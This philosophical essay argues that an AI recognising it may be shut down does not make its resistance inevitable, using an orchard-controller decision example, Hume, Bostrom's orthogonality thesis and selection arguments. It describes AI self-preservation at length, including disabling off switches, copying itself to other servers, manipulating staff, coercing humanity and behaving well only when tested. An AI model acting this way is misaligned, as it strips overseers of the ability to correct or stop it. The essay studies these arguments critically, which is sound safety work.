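# Why an AI's recognition of a threat does not make resistance inevitable

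## State the argument so that each step can be checked

The shutdown problem is how to design artificial agents that let people switch them off. An artificial agent is a computer system that pursues a goal, such as a program that handles a company's email or a robot that sorts parcels. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) requires such an agent to shut down when people request it, not to try to prevent the request, and otherwise to do its work competently. The problem matters because many people answer worries about dangerous AI by saying that we can switch it off, which is no answer if a capable agent would stop us.

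Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that capable agents will tend to seek survival because it is useful for so many goals, a thesis Bostrom called instrumental convergence. Other writers make the stronger claim that an AI capable enough to understand its situation will see that people can shut it down, and that a defensive response then follows by logical necessity.

In this argument, a threat is a possible event, such as shutdown or modification, that would stop the agent or change its goals. Calling it a threat does not imply that the agent minds. An agent recognizes a threat if it correctly believes that the threat exists and correctly estimates how likely it is. Resistance is any action the agent takes to make shutdown or modification less likely, such as copying itself to another server or writing a memo that urges the staff to drop their plan.

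### The argument as its defenders give it

*Driven to Extinction* (Axiom, 2025), published under a pen name on 26 August 2025, defends the inevitability claim at book length. The book grew out of forum essays that the author had signed "A. Nobody", according to a July 2025 forum post with the same title (funnyfranco, 2025).

Axiom calls self-preservation "a logical necessity embedded in any system" with long-term goals. The argument starts from the time such goals take. Axiom describes an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a machine that reasons at human level or better in every domain) instructed to solve climate change over a hundred years. The AGI recognizes that people could deactivate it before it finishes, so it acts without malice to prevent them. Axiom expects such a system to secure itself before it reveals its abilities, perhaps by spreading parts of itself across cloud networks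 or by manipulating the people around it.

In the same chapter, Axiom grants that an AGI without any specific goals "has no reason to preserve itself", and says the trouble begins when someone gives it a task. So even on Axiom's account, intelligence alone does not produce resistance, because the motive has to come from a task.

Axiom's boldest case concerns a benevolent AGI that tells the truth, has no self-interest and exists only to serve human well-being. Axiom argues that some people will still fear it, and that governments and militaries will prepare to destroy it in case it turns on them. The AGI knows this. It cannot help anyone once it is destroyed, so it judges that waiting is too risky and acts first. Axiom gives it two options, eliminating at least part of humanity or governing all of it under total surveillance. Axiom accepts that "the only genuinely altruistic act would be to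 let itself die", but claims that a superintelligent AGI will not permit this.

The case begins with a system that has no self-interest and ends with one that has "a competing priority: its own survival", without explaining where that priority came from. If the AGI values its survival only because it helps people, it has much less reason to survive when doing so would take those people's lives or freedom. A defender could repair the case by adding that the AGI expects to do enormous good later, say by ending most disease, so that a period of coercion would do less harm than losing the AGI. That version is coherent, but it no longer rests on logic alone. It depends on estimates of benefit and harm, which could come out either way.

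Some versions of the argument go straight from recognition to action. A. Nobody writes in *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction* that "the moment AGI recognizes humanity as a risk, it will act preemptively". *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) gives a more careful version, in which a superintelligent machine wants resources that people also need. It correctly recognises that people do not want to give them up and therefore threaten its goals. In this version, people count as a threat only in relation to goals the machine already has.

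Other versions of the argument emphasize reasoning ability. Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014), a short item on Omohundro's example of a chess robot that expects someone to unplug it, includes the line "the more logical the robot, the more likely it is to fight you". The ability in question is skill at predicting outcomes and ranking them by some standard. It can be called "evaluative sophistication", though that is not an established technical term.

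The same ability has also been used as a premise for the opposite conclusion. *The Misconception of AGI as an Existential Threat*, a forum post, argues that cooperation is an AGI's most efficient path because people provide its infrastructure and maintenance, and that its "superior analytical capabilities make this conclusion inevitable". Analytical skill cannot make both conflict and cooperation inevitable. Each argument relies on a further assumption about what the AGI wants and what its circumstances are, and these assumptions are easier to find when the steps are numbered.

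### The four steps

1. A capable agent will believe, correctly, that people may shut it down.
2. It will count being shut down as bad.
3. Resisting will be the best option open to it.
4. It will therefore resist.

There is little reason to dispute step 1, which concerns what the agent knows. A system that can plan a hundred-year project can work out that its computers need power and that people control the supply. We can therefore suppose that every sufficiently capable agent recognises the threat and estimates its probability perfectly.

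Steps 2 to 4 remain open. Knowing that it may be switched off does not tell an AI whether that would be bad. Judging it bad requires a standard, and the off switch does not provide one. *Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction* claims that a self-modifying AI will discard any goal that stands in the way of efficiency. A commenter raised a related objection, asking "Efficiency of what?" and arguing that at least one goal has to survive for the efficiency to serve. The author replied that efficiency is measured by the task people gave the system. That reply is reasonable, and it makes step 2 depend on the content of the task.

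### A small example: the orchard controller

Decision theory, the study of how agents choose under uncertainty, has terms for these steps. Suppose an AI controls an orchard. Its only final goal, the one thing it wants for its own sake, is to produce as much fruit as possible over the next thirty years. Keeping the irrigation pumps working is an instrumental goal, which it wants only because working pumps mean more fruit. Words such as "wants" and "believes" describe how the system ranks outcomes and what probabilities it assigns to them, and do not imply feelings.

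Survival can be either a final goal or an instrumental one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) makes clear that the usual argument treats it as instrumental, but also describes how it could become an end. Suppose people want an agent to shut down, and its training leads it to treat each step towards shutdown as rewarding in itself. The agent may then stay on indefinitely to keep collecting the reward for each step. Unlike the orchard controller, such an agent would have a motive to survive that didn't depend on survival being useful for some other goal.

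The controller's preferences are its ranking of outcomes, and a utility function puts numbers on that ranking. Here utility is tonnes of fruit. The controller believes there is a 30 per cent chance that the owners will switch it off tonight. If it keeps running, the orchard will yield 1,000 tonnes over the thirty years. If the owners switch it off and tend the trees by hand, the orchard will yield 400 tonnes. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The expected utility of leaving the switch alone is 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 400, or 820.

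The controller could instead disable the switch. Suppose that this works 90 per cent of the time and secures the full 1,000 tonnes. The other 10 per cent of the time the owners catch it and rip out the whole irrigation system, and the yield falls to 200. The expected utility of disabling the switch is then 920, so resistance wins. Small changes to the story alter the verdict:

| Situation | Leave the switch alone | Disable the switch | Better option |
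|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 820 | 920 | Disable it |
| Disabling works only 60 per cent of the time | 820 | 680 | Leave it alone |
| After a shutdown, a better controller takes over and gets 1,200 tonnes | 1,060 | 1,000 at most | Leave it alone |

In every row, the controller believes it has a 30 per cent chance of being shut down tonight. When disabling the switch works less often, the controller still counts shutdown as bad, but resisting is no longer its best option, so step 3 fails. With these numbers, resisting is better than leaving the switch alone only if it works more than 77.5 per cent of the time. When a better controller is ready to take over, shutdown leads to more fruit, so step 2 fails. A more intelligent controller would estimate these figures more accurately, but in the last two rows that would only make it surer that it should leave the switch alone.

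Step 4 can fail even in the first row. The figure of 920 leads to resistance only if the controller considers disabling the switch and picks the option with the highest expected utility. A controller that only compares watering schedules will never calculate that figure.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a good argument for step 2. If a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some period, it logically follows that shutdown before the period ends makes the agent less successful. This is correct and applies to many kinds of tasks, but not to the orchard with a better controller in reserve, because the fruit needs a controller but not this particular one. On the later steps, *The Veto Variable* concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". The argument shows that shutdown counts as a loss, but whether resisting is worthwhile depends on how large that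 loss is and what the agent would sacrifice or risk by resisting.

Thorstad points out another gap in the argument. If an agent has more than one final goal, showing that survival serves one of them does not show that it serves the whole set. Suppose the orchard controller also cares, for its own sake, about doing what the owners ask. Disabling the switch may still bring in more fruit, but it now conflicts with that second goal. A defender of the argument has to say what else the agent values and how much weight each goal carries.

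### Necessary, likely, possible

The word "necessity" can attach to two quite different claims:

- Necessarily, if an agent has goal G and resisting serves G best, it has reason to resist.
- The agent will necessarily resist.

The top claim is close to a definition of having a reason, and hardly anyone would deny it. It makes the link between "if" and "then" necessary but leaves open whether any agent satisfies the "if". The bottom claim makes the act itself necessary. Confusing the two is an old mistake in logic, like concluding that a wife must lose her spouse because every widow must have lost one.

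Symbols show what is missing. Let C stand for "the agent is capable and recognises the threat", B for "it has a goal that resisting serves best", R for "it has reason to resist" and A for "it resists". The sign □ means "in every coherent case". The harmless claim is □(B → R), and the inevitability claim is □(C → A). To get from one to the other, a defender needs two more premises:

- □(C → B): capability and recognition guarantee a goal that resisting serves best. This combines steps 2 and 3.
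- □(R → A): an agent with a reason to resist always acts on it. This is the move to step 4.

A single coherent counterexample refutes a claim about every coherent case. It need not be real or probable, as long as it meets the claim's conditions without contradiction. The orchard controller with a better successor is such a counterexample: it is capable, recognises the threat, has a thirty-year goal, and does not resist. A defender might answer that no superintelligent system would have such a convenient goal. That would need its own argument, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom, who take the danger very seriously, hold that intelligent planning can serve any goal. The defender could instead narrow the claim to long-term goals that only this agent can achieve. Step 2 would then hold for that narrower class, but step 3 would still depend on how likely resistance is to succeed and what the agent would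 lose by resisting.

The orchard example does not refute the claim that resistance is likely. One agent that does not resist is consistent with most capable agents resisting, just as one ninety-year-old smoker is consistent with smoking shortening lives. An opponent has to show that resistance is rarer than claimed, and for that both sides must agree on what they are counting, such as all conceivable goals or only the goals that current training methods tend to produce. The claim that resistance is possible is far easier to establish because it needs only one coherent case, such as the one in the first row of the table.

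Most researchers who worry about shutdown make conditional or probabilistic claims, and the orchard controller does not refute any of the claims below. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, says that a system may have a reason to stay active if doing so helps it complete its goal, but denies that every AI system will behave this way. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise deny that every capable AI must resist intervention. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an AI that strongly wants to preserve itself would need some means of stopping people from switching it off, so the condition already includes the motive. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the premise that an agent whose goals would permanently disempower humanity "will be likely to resist" shutdown. This premise combines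 a condition on the agent's goals with a probability.

*Capitalism as the Catalyst for AGI-Induced Human Extinction* argues that resistance is inevitable, but its author conceded to a critic in the comments that not every AGI will behave as the essay describes, and said that "only one needs to". This is a different argument, and in some ways a better one. If each of n systems independently resists with probability p, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 systems, that chance is about 95 per cent if p is one in a hundred, and about 0.03 per cent if p is one in a million. The formula assumes that the systems behave independently, which is doubtful for systems that share a design and a training method. The argument therefore depends on the size of p and on how closely the systems resemble one another, and neither follows from a capable agent's ability to recognise a threat.

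## Separate noticing a threat from minding it

In step 1 the agent believes that people may shut it down, and in step 2 it also regards being shut down as bad. Defenders of the argument often move from the belief to the attitude by using the word "threat", which in ordinary English covers both. A storm is a threat to a bridge if it may bring the bridge down, whereas a rival is a threat to a politician because the politician has something to lose.

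Shutdown is a threat to any agent that runs on a computer, because it would stop the agent. It is also a loss to the agent if the agent ranks it below what would otherwise happen. An interim head teacher may know the exact day her job ends and not count it as a loss, because she took the job in order to hand a working school to somebody else. In a comment thread in the newsletter of Human Progress, an online publication, one contributor gave the example of an intelligent drone instructed simply to find its target and blow itself up. Another replied that such a drone does preserve itself. It has reason to do so until it reaches the target, but its goal is the explosion that destroys it.

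With the word "threat" in place, the argument takes three lines:

- Shutdown is a threat to the agent.
- A rational agent defends itself against threats.
- Therefore a rational agent defends itself against shutdown.

The argument looks sound only if the reader changes the meaning of "threat" between the top line and the middle line. If a threat is any event that would stop the agent, the top line is true, but the head teacher and the drone are counterexamples to the middle line. If a threat is a loss, the middle line is much more plausible, but the defender has to prove the top line.

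Some writers make clear that by "threat" they mean a loss to the system. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that warns of extinction from AI, has written that anything that might interfere with a system's pursuit of its goal is "liable to be treated as a threat". Abecassis (2025), in *A Critique of MIRI's "The Problem"*, quotes that line to attack it, but it is careful, because nobody can apply it without knowing the system's goal. Axiom is less careful, and writes that once an AGI recognises that people can deactivate it, "rational self-interest dictates" that it will act to avoid this. That claim assumes the AGI already has a motive, self-interest, which does not come from recognising that it can be deactivated.

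Abecassis makes a similar mistake while arguing for the opposite side. Bostrom's paperclip maximiser is an imaginary AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. Abecassis objects that it would end by converting itself, "violating the most basic principle of self-preservation", and calls this a self-contradiction. But it is a contradiction only if the maximiser wants to survive for its own sake. If it wants only paperclips, it should turn itself into the last few once the other matter has run out, and count that as a gain.

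### What the axioms of decision theory leave open

The standard theories of rational choice do not require an agent to mind being stopped.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), began with preferences between lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. The usual modern statement of their theory has four axioms:

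- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them (an assumption that some philosophers reject).
- Transitivity: if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.

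An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them, so that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage did not assume that the probabilities are known. He showed that if an agent's preferences between actions meet a somewhat longer list of axioms, those preferences determine both the agent's utilities and the probabilities it assigns to events.

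None of these axioms mentions survival or any other particular outcome. They only restrict how preferences fit together, so an agent that satisfies them would still satisfy them if you reversed all its preferences. The reversed agent still ranks every pair, and its ranking still has no cycles. A gamble that was exactly as good as B still is, and adding the same C to both sides still doesn't change the order. The only difference is that the agent's utility function is now −u instead of u.

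Reversing an agent's preferences also leaves its probabilities unchanged in Savage's theory. Savage inferred what an agent believes from how it bets. If the original agent thinks rain is more likely than snow, it would rather have a prize depend on rain than on snow. The reversed agent sees the prize as a penalty, so it would rather have the penalty depend on snow, a preference it would have only if it also thought rain was more likely. So for every coherent agent that ranks shutdown last, there is another that assigns the same probabilities and ranks shutdown first.

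One could change only the utility an agent assigns to shutdown and leave its other utilities alone. The resulting preferences would still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because any assignment of numbers to a finite list of outcomes produces preferences that do.

The theories also don't specify how preferences should change over time. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) observe that the usual approach in AI takes a system's utilities as given and keeps them fixed however capable the system becomes. They cite the philosopher Olav Vassend, who found nothing in the formal theory that prevents an agent from updating its utilities while leaving its probabilities unchanged. The mathematics therefore neither supports nor rules out a defender's hope that a cleverer agent will come to dislike shutdown.

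Suppose the orchard's owners put two controllers, Fruit and Water, in charge of identical plots. Fruit has the original controller's goal, while Water aims to keep as much water as possible in the aquifer under the trees. The owners have fixed the watering schedule, so neither controller can change how much the pumps draw while it is running. Both accept the original estimates of a 30 per cent chance of shutdown tonight and a 90 per cent chance that disabling the switch would work. If the owners catch a controller trying to disable the switch, they will replace the irrigation system with open ditches, which waste a lot of water.

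| What happens | Fruit grown (tonnes) | Water drawn (megalitres) |
|---|---|---|
| The controller keeps running | 1,000 | 600 |
| The owners switch it off and tend the trees by hand | 400 | 200 |
| The owners catch it disabling the switch | 200 | 600 |

Fruit still calculates an expected 920 tonnes if it disables the switch and 820 if it doesn't, so it disables the switch. Water calculates that the orchard will draw an expected 0.7 × 600 + 0.3 × 200 = 480 megalitres if it leaves the switch alone, and 600 if it interferes, whether or not the owners catch it. It leaves the switch alone because that gives the lower expected draw.

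If both controllers learn that the true chance of shutdown is 60 per cent, Fruit has more reason to disable the switch and Water has more reason to leave it alone. Fruit's advantage from disabling it rises from 100 tonnes to 280, while Water's advantage from leaving it alone rises from 120 megalitres to 240.

A defender could fairly object to the fixed schedule. If Water controlled the pumps, it might prefer to stay on and close the valves itself, and then its survival would be useful to it. But that objection depends on what Water wants and what it can do. Beliefs don't give an agent a final goal, but once it has one, they matter a great deal because the agent uses them to work out what shutdown would mean for that goal.

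### Hume, Smith and the orthogonality thesis

David Hume held in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reasoning can influence conduct in two ways, by informing us that something we care about exists and by showing us how to get it, but that the caring has to come from elsewhere. "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions", he wrote. He counted any desire or aversion as a passion. Hume thought it would not be contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease. An AI that accepted shutdown to save its operators a small inconvenience would be making much the same choice.

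Michael Smith's 1987 paper "The Humean Theory of Motivation" is the best-known modern defence of the view. It uses an idea called direction of fit. Beliefs are meant to fit the world, so if I believe there is milk in the fridge and find none, the belief tends to disappear. A desire for milk in the fridge stays when I find none, and leads me to go to the shop. Smith argued that having a reason that actually motivates you means having a goal, that having a goal means being disposed to make the world fit it, and that a state of that kind is a desire.

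"The owners can switch me off" is a belief in this sense. If the owners remove the switch, a well-functioning agent stops believing it. The belief alone does not dispose the agent to remove the switch.

Some philosophers reply that one mental state could both describe an act and motivate a response to it, so that seeing an act as cruel, for instance, would also put you off it. Smith answered in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people can make such a judgement without being motivated by it, as when people in deep depression still judge that they ought to do something but feel no inclination to do it. But he also argued that a rational person who judges an act desirable will come to want to do it, which is closer to what a defender of the inevitability claim needs.

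In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) applied this debate to machines and named the orthogonality thesis, which states that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which is close to what this report calls evaluative sophistication. His examples of final goals include counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and calculating the digits of pi forever.

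Hume's theory would support the thesis, but Bostrom deliberately did not rely on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, the thesis would still hold if a strong enough standing desire could outweigh them, or if an agent could become extremely intelligent without forming them. It would also hold if engineers could build a mind in which nothing corresponds to belief or desire as we know them.

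The "almost" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not remain intelligent for long. Similarly, an agent that badly wants to be off may not run for long. An agent that is indifferent to being switched off doesn't have this problem, and it is enough to refute the claim that every capable agent will resist.

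The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a forum essay, criticizes writers on AI risk for defending that modest claim and then writing as though they had shown hostile AI to be likely. This is a good criticism, and it applies equally to an optimist who cites the thesis as evidence that real systems will not care whether people switch them off.

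### The case that good evaluation brings motives with it

Thomas Nagel argued against Hume in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He accepted that anyone who acts for a reason can be said to want to do what they did, but denied that the desire always comes first. Suppose I learn that I will have toothache next week unless I see a dentist today, and I feel nothing about it now. In Nagel's view, my future reason to want relief gives me a reason to book an appointment, and recognising this can be enough to make me want to. He thought that people who remain unmoved are failing to treat the present as one moment among others in a single life.

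If prudence works like that, a capable AI might acquire motives simply by understanding its own future. But these motives would be present concerns for reasons it will have later. In the dentist case, the later reason comes from next week's toothache. After a shutdown, there may be no later suffering for the AI to take into account. The shutdown would prevent work the AI would otherwise have done, but whether it has reason to mind that depends on what reasons it already had. Nagel's account explains how a future reason can motivate someone now, but a defender of step 2 still has to show that the AI would have such a reason.

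Derek Parfit attacked the idea that rationality requires only that our desires be coherent. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care what will happen to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over the mildest pain on Monday, even though he knows that when Tuesday comes he will suffer like anyone else. Parfit thought this preference was irrational although it involves no mistake about the facts.

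Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will suffer on any future Tuesday, and argued that this indifference is irrational. Bostrom takes no stand on whether Parfit was right. The man may be unreasonable, but he can still be superb at predicting and planning, the skills that make a machine powerful. A machine that was indifferent to being shut down on future Tuesdays could predict next Tuesday's shutdown to the minute and do nothing to prevent it.

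Indifference to shutdown is not obviously a quirk of this kind, so a defender can't rule it out just by arguing that a truly superintelligent AI would be rational in Parfit's fuller sense. Parfit's man seems mad because whether he cares about agony depends on the date. An agent that doesn't value its own continuation as such makes no arbitrary distinction like that. Relying on Parfit is also awkward for the defender, since the same book argues that personal identity is not what matters in survival.

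Müller and Cannon challenge orthogonality most directly. They think the standard case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. When its supporters say a superintelligent AI would escape human control, they mean general intelligence, like ours but greater. When they say intelligence can serve any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a goal somebody else has set. People with general intelligence can reflect on their goals and sometimes give them up, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a machine with more of it could not do the same.

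Müller and Cannon illustrate the point with an imaginary program called AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved descendant of the system that mastered the board game Go. In the usual story, it can think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and plan a bank robbery to pay for a bribe, but it apparently cannot think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". They ask why a system that can think beyond the game to its power supply should be unable to question the game's importance.

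This is a strong objection to the view that an agent cannot reason about its final goals. It is weaker against the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom stated it, because an agent may reconsider its goal and keep it. AlphaGo+++ could fully understand why people rank kindness above Go and still keep playing. To change its mind, it would need a standard by which the new goal was better, and if its only standard is winning at Go, it will judge the new goal worse. Müller and Cannon anticipate the reply that all evaluation is relative to a utility function. They answer that this is a form of relativism, which those who warn of AI risk have neither stated openly nor argued for. They also think an AI could see what it ought to do but lack the will to do it, though they say this position would need its own defence.

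*The Superwisdom Thesis*, a long forum essay that predicts a benign superintelligence, goes much further. It treats the skill of telling better from worse as part of intelligence, and says that intelligent agents have "evaluative sophistication", the ability to detect objective value. On this view, there is no gap between recognising something and being moved by it, so a system that recognises that a sphere encloses the most volume for its surface area will also see other shapes as inferior and want to improve on them.

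A shape is inferior only relative to some purpose. A tank designer prefers a sphere because it has the least surface for its volume, and an engineer designing a radiator avoids it for the same reason, adding fins to get as much surface as possible. The two engineers agree about the geometry. The essay gets a motive out of this fact by tacitly assuming that the purpose is to hold the most with the least material, but the fact is equally compatible with other purposes.

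### A dilemma for the inevitability claim

These disputes may never end, but the claim that resistance is inevitable faces a problem whichever side is right. Suppose first that Hume was right and evaluation supplies no motives of its own. An AI can then recognise the threat of shutdown without being inclined to resist it. Any motive to resist must come from its training, instructions or design, so anyone who argues that resistance is inevitable has to address those.

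Suppose instead that Hume was wrong, and that an AI that evaluates well enough will be moved by the reasons it finds. It might find a reason to preserve itself, but it might also find that it has been harming people, that it promised to stop when asked, or that the people affected have a right to decide. Müller and Cannon say a general intelligence should be able to reach the thought that keeping promises is better than breaking them. An AI that follows reasons will accept shutdown when the reasons to accept it are stronger than the reasons to resist.

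An AI moved by moral reasons might have good ones to resist if its overseers were about to use its replacement for a massacre. Its conclusions also might not suit us. *The Superwisdom Thesis* predicts that advanced AI will see the value in humanity and preserve it, but Abecassis, who defends that essay, speaks of "selective preservation" at whatever scale lets human qualities flourish. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for regarding human extinction as the ethically best outcome, although they don't endorse it. Rejecting Hume therefore doesn't guarantee safety. It makes resistance depend on what the reasons are, and recognizing a threat doesn't settle that.

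The defender could claim that evaluation produces the same motive, survival, in every agent. The nearest thing to an argument for this comes from Kantian philosophy. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard argues that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing their own capacity to reflect and choose. If that applied to machines, every reflective machine would have to place some value on itself. But Korsgaard also argues that this commitment extends to everyone else's capacity to reflect and choose. An AI persuaded by her whole argument would also have to take its overseers' choices seriously, including a choice to switch it off.

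The dilemma applies to Axiom's claim that a truly superintelligent AGI, even a benevolent one, "will not allow" its own destruction. Axiom makes the familiar point about long-term goals and adds that intelligence is by nature a process of optimisation.

If greater intelligence does not change an AGI's goals, this AGI still wants only what is good for people and is better at finding the act that serves them. Axiom describes that act as letting itself die, so a more intelligent AGI should be quicker to do it. Elsewhere, Axiom predicts that AGI will rewrite its objectives and warns that a superior mind may reinterpret any constraints its designers build in. If intelligence can change an AGI's goals in this way, its attachment to survival is as open to revision as anything else.

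Near the end of the passage, Axiom allows that a benevolent AGI might find a way to survive without coercing anyone ("Maybe it could"), then asks whether the reader would bet all of humanity on it. That is a reasonable question about how much risk to accept. But if an AGI might survive without coercing anyone, then coercion is not logically necessary.

### Why the inference feels compelling

If an animal notices a threat, we can nearly always safely infer that it minds the threat. A gazelle that spotted lions but felt no urge to run would have left few descendants, as would one that had the urge but couldn't spot lions. Natural selection favoured detection and defence together over so many generations that every creature we know well has both, and we rarely need to think of them separately.

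Danger therefore looks like a property of the dangerous thing. Bostrom illustrates this kind of error with an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazines often showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and presumably never asked why a giant insect would too. An off switch can look threatening in the same way to somebody who imagines being the machine.

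Film has strengthened the habit. In *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don't)*, Boudry recalls the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills most of the crew after learning that they mean to disconnect it, then pleads with the last survivor as he pulls out its memory. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who says that since AI systems never went through natural selection, "intelligence and survival are decoupled".

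This explains why people would find the inference natural even if it were invalid. But machines might still acquire a drive to survive in some other way.

### Whether selection could give AI the same drive

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks AI systems may acquire a drive for self-preservation through natural selection. As Boudry sets out the argument, selection doesn't require genes or flesh, only the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and some traits help their bearers survive and multiply. AI systems vary from company to company, and each generation of models builds on the one before. Successful models attract money and imitators, while others disappear. Hendrycks adds that competing companies and armed forces will hand over more and more decisions to AI and adopt whatever works best, and he expects the winners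 to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints". A drive for self-preservation would spread among them without anyone intending it.

This is a much better argument than the one from recognition, because it explains where the motive comes from. It is also about what is likely, since a system without that history could foresee its own shutdown just as clearly and have no drive to prevent it.

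In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI development meets the minimal definition of natural selection but deny that selfishness follows. They use a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. The most important one here is whether selection is blind or directed by someone. Dog breeding satisfies all of Lewontin's conditions, yet it has mostly produced friendly dogs because breeders don't breed the ones that bite. Boudry's test for domestication is control over reproduction. By that test, today's AI is thoroughly domesticated, since people decide which models to develop and release.

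Boudry does not think commercial competition changes this, as long as customers want safe products. Airlines compete fiercely, and flying has become far safer. Even hostile governments do not want a weapon that attacks its makers.

Boudry admits that domestication has limits, since cattle still struggle at slaughter after thousands of years of breeding. He contrasts them with an animal in a Douglas Adams novel that comes to the restaurant table and recommends its own shoulder. He suggests that AI developers should aim for something similar, a system with no instinct to stay on. Developers have one advantage over cattle breeders, who had to start with animals that already wanted to live.

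The argument resumed in April 2026, when three researchers warned that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution may soon emerge, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute. Boudry published a commentary, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered it in July in *Reply to Boudry* (Viktor Müller is a biologist, not the philosopher who wrote with Cannon). They argue that even careful breeding can go wrong, because breeders of complex AI will have to judge systems by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare and catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have broken into computers to do it. They do not attribute this to evolution, but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

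Boudry replies that breeders always worked this way, choosing dogs for millennia by how they looked and behaved while knowing nothing about genetics. That is true, but a dog cannot work out what the breeder is looking for. If a capable AI can, rewarding docile behaviour may favour both docile systems and systems that behave well whenever they expect a test. Boudry and Friederich's case is strongest for traits that the people doing the selecting can observe.

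Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, also argues that people use the word "goal" both for an animal's persistent drives, which are tied to a sense of self and a deep impulse to stay alive, and for a program's narrow targets, which depend on the context. When a language model appears to deceive someone, Boudry says, it is reproducing a human pattern and has no stake in the outcome, since its future copies do not depend on whether the deception works. He may be right that it has no stake, but resistance is a matter of what a system does, so a model that copied itself to another server in imitation of a frightened person would still be resisting shutdown. One of Boudry's readers similarly objected that AI does not need to be conscious to develop selfish strategies for copying itself if its environment rewards open-ended optimisation.

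The two sides agree about the extreme case. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent AIs that went "feral", reproducing on their own and competing without human supervision, could be a grave danger. Boudry thinks such systems might well resist being unplugged, and he supports his opponents' proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents.

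## Check whether the goal requires the agent to survive

An agent with no survival instinct can still have a good reason to survive, because most jobs go better if whoever is doing them keeps working. This is the best reply to the objection that recognizing a threat doesn't give an agent a motive to resist. On this view, the motive still has to come from the agent's goal, but nearly any goal will provide one.

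### The chess robot, the coffee robot and Bostrom's thesis

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicted that a robot with the seemingly harmless goal of playing chess would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, even if nobody programmed it to do these things. As Chin summarizes the reasoning, a disabled system makes no further progress towards almost any objective, so a system that pursues an objective rationally will try to stay on. Omohundro (2016) argued in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that if your goal is to play good chess, and you will play none once somebody turns you off, you should try to stay on.

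Omohundro called these tendencies drives and said they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He repeated the condition in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), where a system acts on its drives "unless something explicitly contradicts them". So we should expect these drives by default, but resistance is not a logical necessity, because the drives can be counteracted.

Stuart Russell (2019), a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point with a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has an incentive to disable its own off switch because, as Russell writes in his slides, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

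Taken literally, the premises imply only that the robot must survive until the coffee arrives. If the kitchen is two minutes away and nobody is near the switch, the robot will survive that long without disabling it. The robot's conclusion also requires that somebody may well press the switch before the coffee arrives and that disabling it is the robot's best response. Russell is criticizing the practice of giving machines fixed objectives, and the 2019 slides add that a robot uncertain about its objective "won't behave this way".

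Russell and Peter Norvig come closer to claiming necessity in their standard AI textbook. In a passage that *The Veto Variable* quotes, they describe a chess machine that blackmails its opponent and hijacks extra computing power, and call this "a logical consequence of defining winning as the sole objective". This depends on the word "sole", because a machine that also had other objectives might not do it.

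Bostrom turned these examples into a general thesis that some instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and so are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He was even more cautious about survival, saying that agents that place no value on survival for its own sake would care about it "to some degree" under "a fairly wide range of conditions", because an agent that survives can often act later to help achieve its goal. Bostrom also disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge like hunger. He pointed out that filing a tax return helps people get most of the things they want, but we wouldn't normally say that anyone has a drive to do it.

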